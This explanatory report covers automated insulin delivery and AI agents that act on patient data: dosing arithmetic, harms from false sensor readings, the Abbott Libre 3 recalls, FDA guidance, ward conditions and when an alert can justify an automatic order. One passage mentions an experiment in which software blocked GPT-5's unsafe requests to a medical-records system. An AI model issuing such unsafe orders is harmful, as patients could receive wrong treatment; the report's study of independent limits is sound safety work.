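### How automated insulin delivery works

Insulin delivery has already moved from advice to control. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need a supply from outside. Too little insulin causes damage over hours and years, while too much can make a person unconscious within an hour or two. An automated system repeats four steps, day and night:

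1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells.
2. Software estimates where the glucose level is heading.
3. A dosing rule sets the amount of insulin.
4. A pump delivers it under the skin.

Each step adds delay. Glucose in the fluid lags behind glucose in the blood by several minutes. If the lag is ten minutes and the sensor sends a reading every five, the software may be acting on a level 15 minutes old. If the true level is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) each minute, the reading can be 30 mg/dL too high. The insulin then takes an hour or more to have its full effect. Most systems still ask the user to announce meals, because a meal can raise glucose faster than the pump can respond.

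A simplified dosing rule looks like this:

dose = (reading − target) ÷ (fall in glucose per unit of insulin) − insulin still active

Suppose the target glucose is 110 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and half a unit from an earlier dose is still working. A reading of 210 then calls for (210 − 110) ÷ 50 − 0.5 = 1.5 units. If the software didn't subtract the insulin still working, it would respond to every high reading with another full dose before the previous one had taken full effect.

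No sensor measures the active insulin, so the software calculates it from its own record of doses. If the pump's tube comes loose, the record shows insulin that never reached the patient, and the software may wrongly hold back the next dose. A trading agent makes the same kind of error when it miscounts its shares, and both agents need a separate check on whether their actions took effect.

The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. After an overdose, it can only stop delivery, and the insulin under the skin keeps working for hours. The patient needs sugar or an injection of glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. Most pumps can deliver neither, so the system depends on a person to recover from its most dangerous error.

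### A false high and a false low

A reading that is too high leads to too much insulin. Suppose the true level is 130 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 200. With no insulin active, the rule calls for 1.8 units, which lowers glucose by 90 and leaves the patient at 40, far below the usual lower limit of 70. Small doses and frequent readings don't prevent this if the sensor keeps reading 70 mg/dL too high, because the software will bring the reading down to its target of 110, when the true level is 40.

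A limit on the pump's rate gives people time to notice a fault. If the pump can add no more than half a unit an hour above the normal background supply, it can add one unit in two hours, which lowers the level from 130 to 80. The level could reach 40 within four hours. The limit protects the patient only if an alarm, a blood test or another person detects the fault in the meantime. At night, the patient may sleep through the early symptoms.

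If the sensor reading is too low, the patient gets too little insulin. Suppose the patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL but the sensor reads 60. The software stops the pump, which normally supplies one unit of insulin an hour. After three hours, the patient has missed three units, and their glucose may be about 350. The system may also sound a low-glucose alarm that leads the patient to eat sugar, which raises their glucose further. Without insulin, someone with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acid in the blood, within hours.

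Stopping the pump is therefore safe only for a short time. When the sensor's signal disappears, a better fallback is the background rate the patient's doctor has set, because it doesn't depend on a reading. But this fallback starts only if the software detects a problem, so believable but false readings don't trigger it.

### The Abbott sensor recall

In one fault of this kind, certain Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors could read lower than the true glucose level. Abbott asked customers to stop using them on 24 November 2025. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists the recall as Class I, the most serious type. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

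HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* says that the fault affected about 3 million sensors. At one count, just over 700 injuries had been reported worldwide. About 60 of them, and none of the deaths, had occurred in the United States. These figures don't provide a reliable injury rate, because some injuries may not have been reported and an injury associated with a sensor wasn't necessarily caused by it.

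The FDA describes harm that results from users' own decisions. A user who believes a falsely low glucose reading may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay an insulin dose. Some people connect these sensors to insulin delivery devices, but the FDA doesn't attribute the harm to automatic pumps. The recall is therefore evidence about false readings in general and doesn't show that automation made the harm worse.

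This case also shows why having a person make the decision may not prevent harm. Abbott sells the sensors to replace most finger-prick blood tests, so many users have no second measurement when they decide. A person who receives the same false number as the pump may make the same mistake. Abbott advises users to do a blood test when the reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations, but a falsely low reading of 80 may not look suspicious to someone who feels well. A routine blood test at a fixed time would catch some errors that a test prompted by symptoms would miss.

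An earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors, in 2024, illustrates the opposite harm. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) quotes the FDA's warning that the inaccurate readings could cause severe low blood sugar, seizures, coma and death. A falsely high reading could have these effects if it led to extra insulin. The manufacturer had reports of two injuries and no deaths.

### Evidence of benefit

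These harms should be compared with those of ordinary treatment. People who manage their own insulin miscalculate doses, forget them and sleep through low glucose. Randomised trials have found that people with type 1 diabetes spend more of the day in the target glucose range with automated delivery than with a pump they adjust themselves. A gain of 10 percentage points, for example, would mean 2.4 more hours in range every day. This evidence is stronger than that for the sepsis alerts, because the trials randomly assigned patients to automated or self-adjusted delivery and measured the effect on them.

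But trials are too small to reveal rare faults. If a bad batch of sensors seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 200 users has a 98% chance of including no such injury. In Abbott's recall, the fault affected only certain production lots, so even a large trial would have missed it if the sensors came from other lots. A patient can reasonably prefer automated delivery based on the trial evidence, but still needs a way to detect a faulty sensor.

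### What the FDA expects

In its guidance on closed-loop devices, in which a measurement controls treatment directly, the FDA considers the sensor, the software and the pump as one system. It asks makers to analyse how each part could fail, to specify when automatic control may begin, and to design what happens when it has to end. A device with an accurate sensor and a reliable pump still doesn't meet these expectations if its software responds badly to a missing reading.

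The FDA has become less strict about software that only advises. US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that it supports a professional's decision with recommendations. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026 and removed its discussion of two factors that could have counted against an exemption: how automated the software is, including the risk that people trust it too readily, and how urgent the decision is. Both factors are important for a sepsis alert, whether or not the product is exempt.

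The FDA treats autonomy as central in its August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scale that runs from providing information, such as a risk score, to acting independently, such as by prescribing a drug. A second scale rates how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that risk increases along both scales.

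The paper also suggests testing these devices somewhat as hospitals test new doctors, since nobody can try every possible input. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a maker would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication. The maker would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, using methods that range from tests on old patient records and shadow mode to a randomised trial. Doctors' exams are an imperfect guide, because examiners can assume that a person who answers 200 questions sensibly won't fail on a trivial rewording of one of them, and that assumption may not hold for these devices.

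Another proposal is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Abbott's recall shows the risk of this approach, because monitoring identified the faulty sensors only after hundreds of people had reported serious injuries. The maker of an agent that gives doses would need to detect faults from the data before injury reports arrive, for example by noticing that a batch of sensors reads lower than users' blood tests.

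None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency asked for comments by 19 October 2026. Taylor reports that the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include draft advice on generative AI and final guidance on AI-enabled devices in general.

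### Conditions on an actual ward

A device can meet a regulator's expectations and still not suit a particular ward. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises designers to base the operating conditions on what staff really do ("work-as-done") rather than on "work-as-imagined". Its example is a pump that adjusts an infusion by itself but needs a nurse if the patient unexpectedly gets worse.

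A nurse may not come as soon as an alarm sounds, even if the design assumes she will, because she may be helping another patient wash. A colleague may silence the alarm without knowing what it means, or a porter may take the patient to a scanner where the sensor doesn't work. The York guidance therefore recommends that designers cover emergencies and maintenance as well as routine use. They should record the order of tasks, the information each task needs, and what else staff are doing at the time.

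It suggests two methods for this. Hierarchical task analysis divides a goal, such as "change the infusion bag", into smaller steps and states the order in which people do them. The functional resonance analysis method examines how each activity varies from day to day and how those variations combine. For example, a late blood test, a busy nurse and a shift change may each be harmless but together could leave a patient on the wrong dose for an hour. A list of component faults would not include this case, because no component has failed.

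An assessor could apply the same advice to sepsis alerts by following some of them for a week. The official procedure may require a nurse to see each flagged patient within 15 minutes. The assessor may find from the log that this happens during the day, but that at night the alerts go to a doctor who covers four wards. The operating domain should then include the number of staff available, and the hospital should test the alerts at night.

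### Language models in patient monitoring

A language model can use parts of the record that older prediction models ignore. Dutta and colleagues describe newer sepsis models that extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes, such as a patient's confusion, which may not appear among the vital signs. They expect using these notes could improve later versions of Epic's model.

However, the notes also contain clinicians' suspicions in plain words. If a nurse writes "possible infection, doctor informed", a language model can predict sepsis very accurately without giving the doctor any new information. It is therefore even more important to exclude scores from after staff have acted when testing these models, and the test should also exclude notes written after the first suspicion. Notes can also be hours out of date, because a busy nurse may write them at the end of a shift.

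Monitoring a patient is also a different task from giving orders. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, software blocked GPT-5's unsafe requests to a medical-records system. The result supports independent limits on orders, but it doesn't show that a language model can watch a patient reliably through a 12-hour night.

Advice can also lead to action through conversation. According to Mondaq's account of the FDA paper, an exchange that begins with general information can gradually turn into treatment directions. A patient might ask what a glucose reading means and, ten messages later, receive a specific insulin dose. The FDA is considering whether a reminder to talk to a doctor makes such an answer any less directive. Preventing the pump from accepting any dose that comes from the conversation would be a firmer control.

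### When an alert becomes a dose

A hospital could turn the sepsis agent into a treatment agent by letting it order antibiotics whenever it would have sent an alert. The model and its accuracy would stay the same. But at the threshold used in the Massachusetts test, about 220 patients a day who didn't have sepsis would receive antibiotics they might not need. Those antibiotics could cause allergic reactions and contribute to resistant bacteria.

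A simple calculation shows why the same prediction can justify one action and not the other. Suppose early treatment of a patient with sepsis has a benefit of *B*, and the action has a cost of *C* for a patient without it. The agent should act only if the chance of sepsis is above:

C ÷ (B + C)

If *B* is 100 and the burden of a nurse's visit is 1, an alert is worthwhile when the chance is above about 1%. If the harm from unnecessary antibiotics is 20, an automatic order is worthwhile only above about 17%. An alert that is right 13% of the time therefore justifies a nurse's visit but not an automatic order. Dutta and colleagues similarly found that Epic's model was useful only where the consequences of a false alarm were small, and they found no threshold at which more than half of its alerts were correct.

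The change also affects what an assessor needs to ask.

| Subject | When the agent sends an alert | When the agent gives a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | How many cases does it miss, and how many false alerts can staff handle? | What is the largest dose that a false reading can cause? |
| Sensor | Is it equally accurate for every group of patients? | How long can it be wrong in one direction before a separate measurement reveals the error? |
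| Delay | Does the alert come before staff have acted? | How much can the patient change between the measurement and the drug's full effect? |
| Limits | How often may it repeat an alert? | How much will the pump deliver in an hour or a day, whatever the software requests? |
| Lost signal | Do staff know that monitoring has stopped? | What dose continues without a reading, and for how long is that safe? |
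| People | Who responds at 3 a.m.? | Who can treat an overdose, and do they have what they need? |
| Evidence | Do patients receive treatment sooner? | Do patients do better in a randomised trial, and can the maker detect rare faults afterwards? |

A designer can also give the agent more than alerts but less than full control. Some insulin pumps can automatically pause delivery when glucose is low or falling but leave every increase to the user. A falsely high reading can't cause an automatic overdose with these pumps, although the user may still act on it. A falsely low reading can still leave the patient without insulin, so the pump should resume the background rate after a fixed time, even if the sensor still reads low, and sound an alarm that prompts a blood test.
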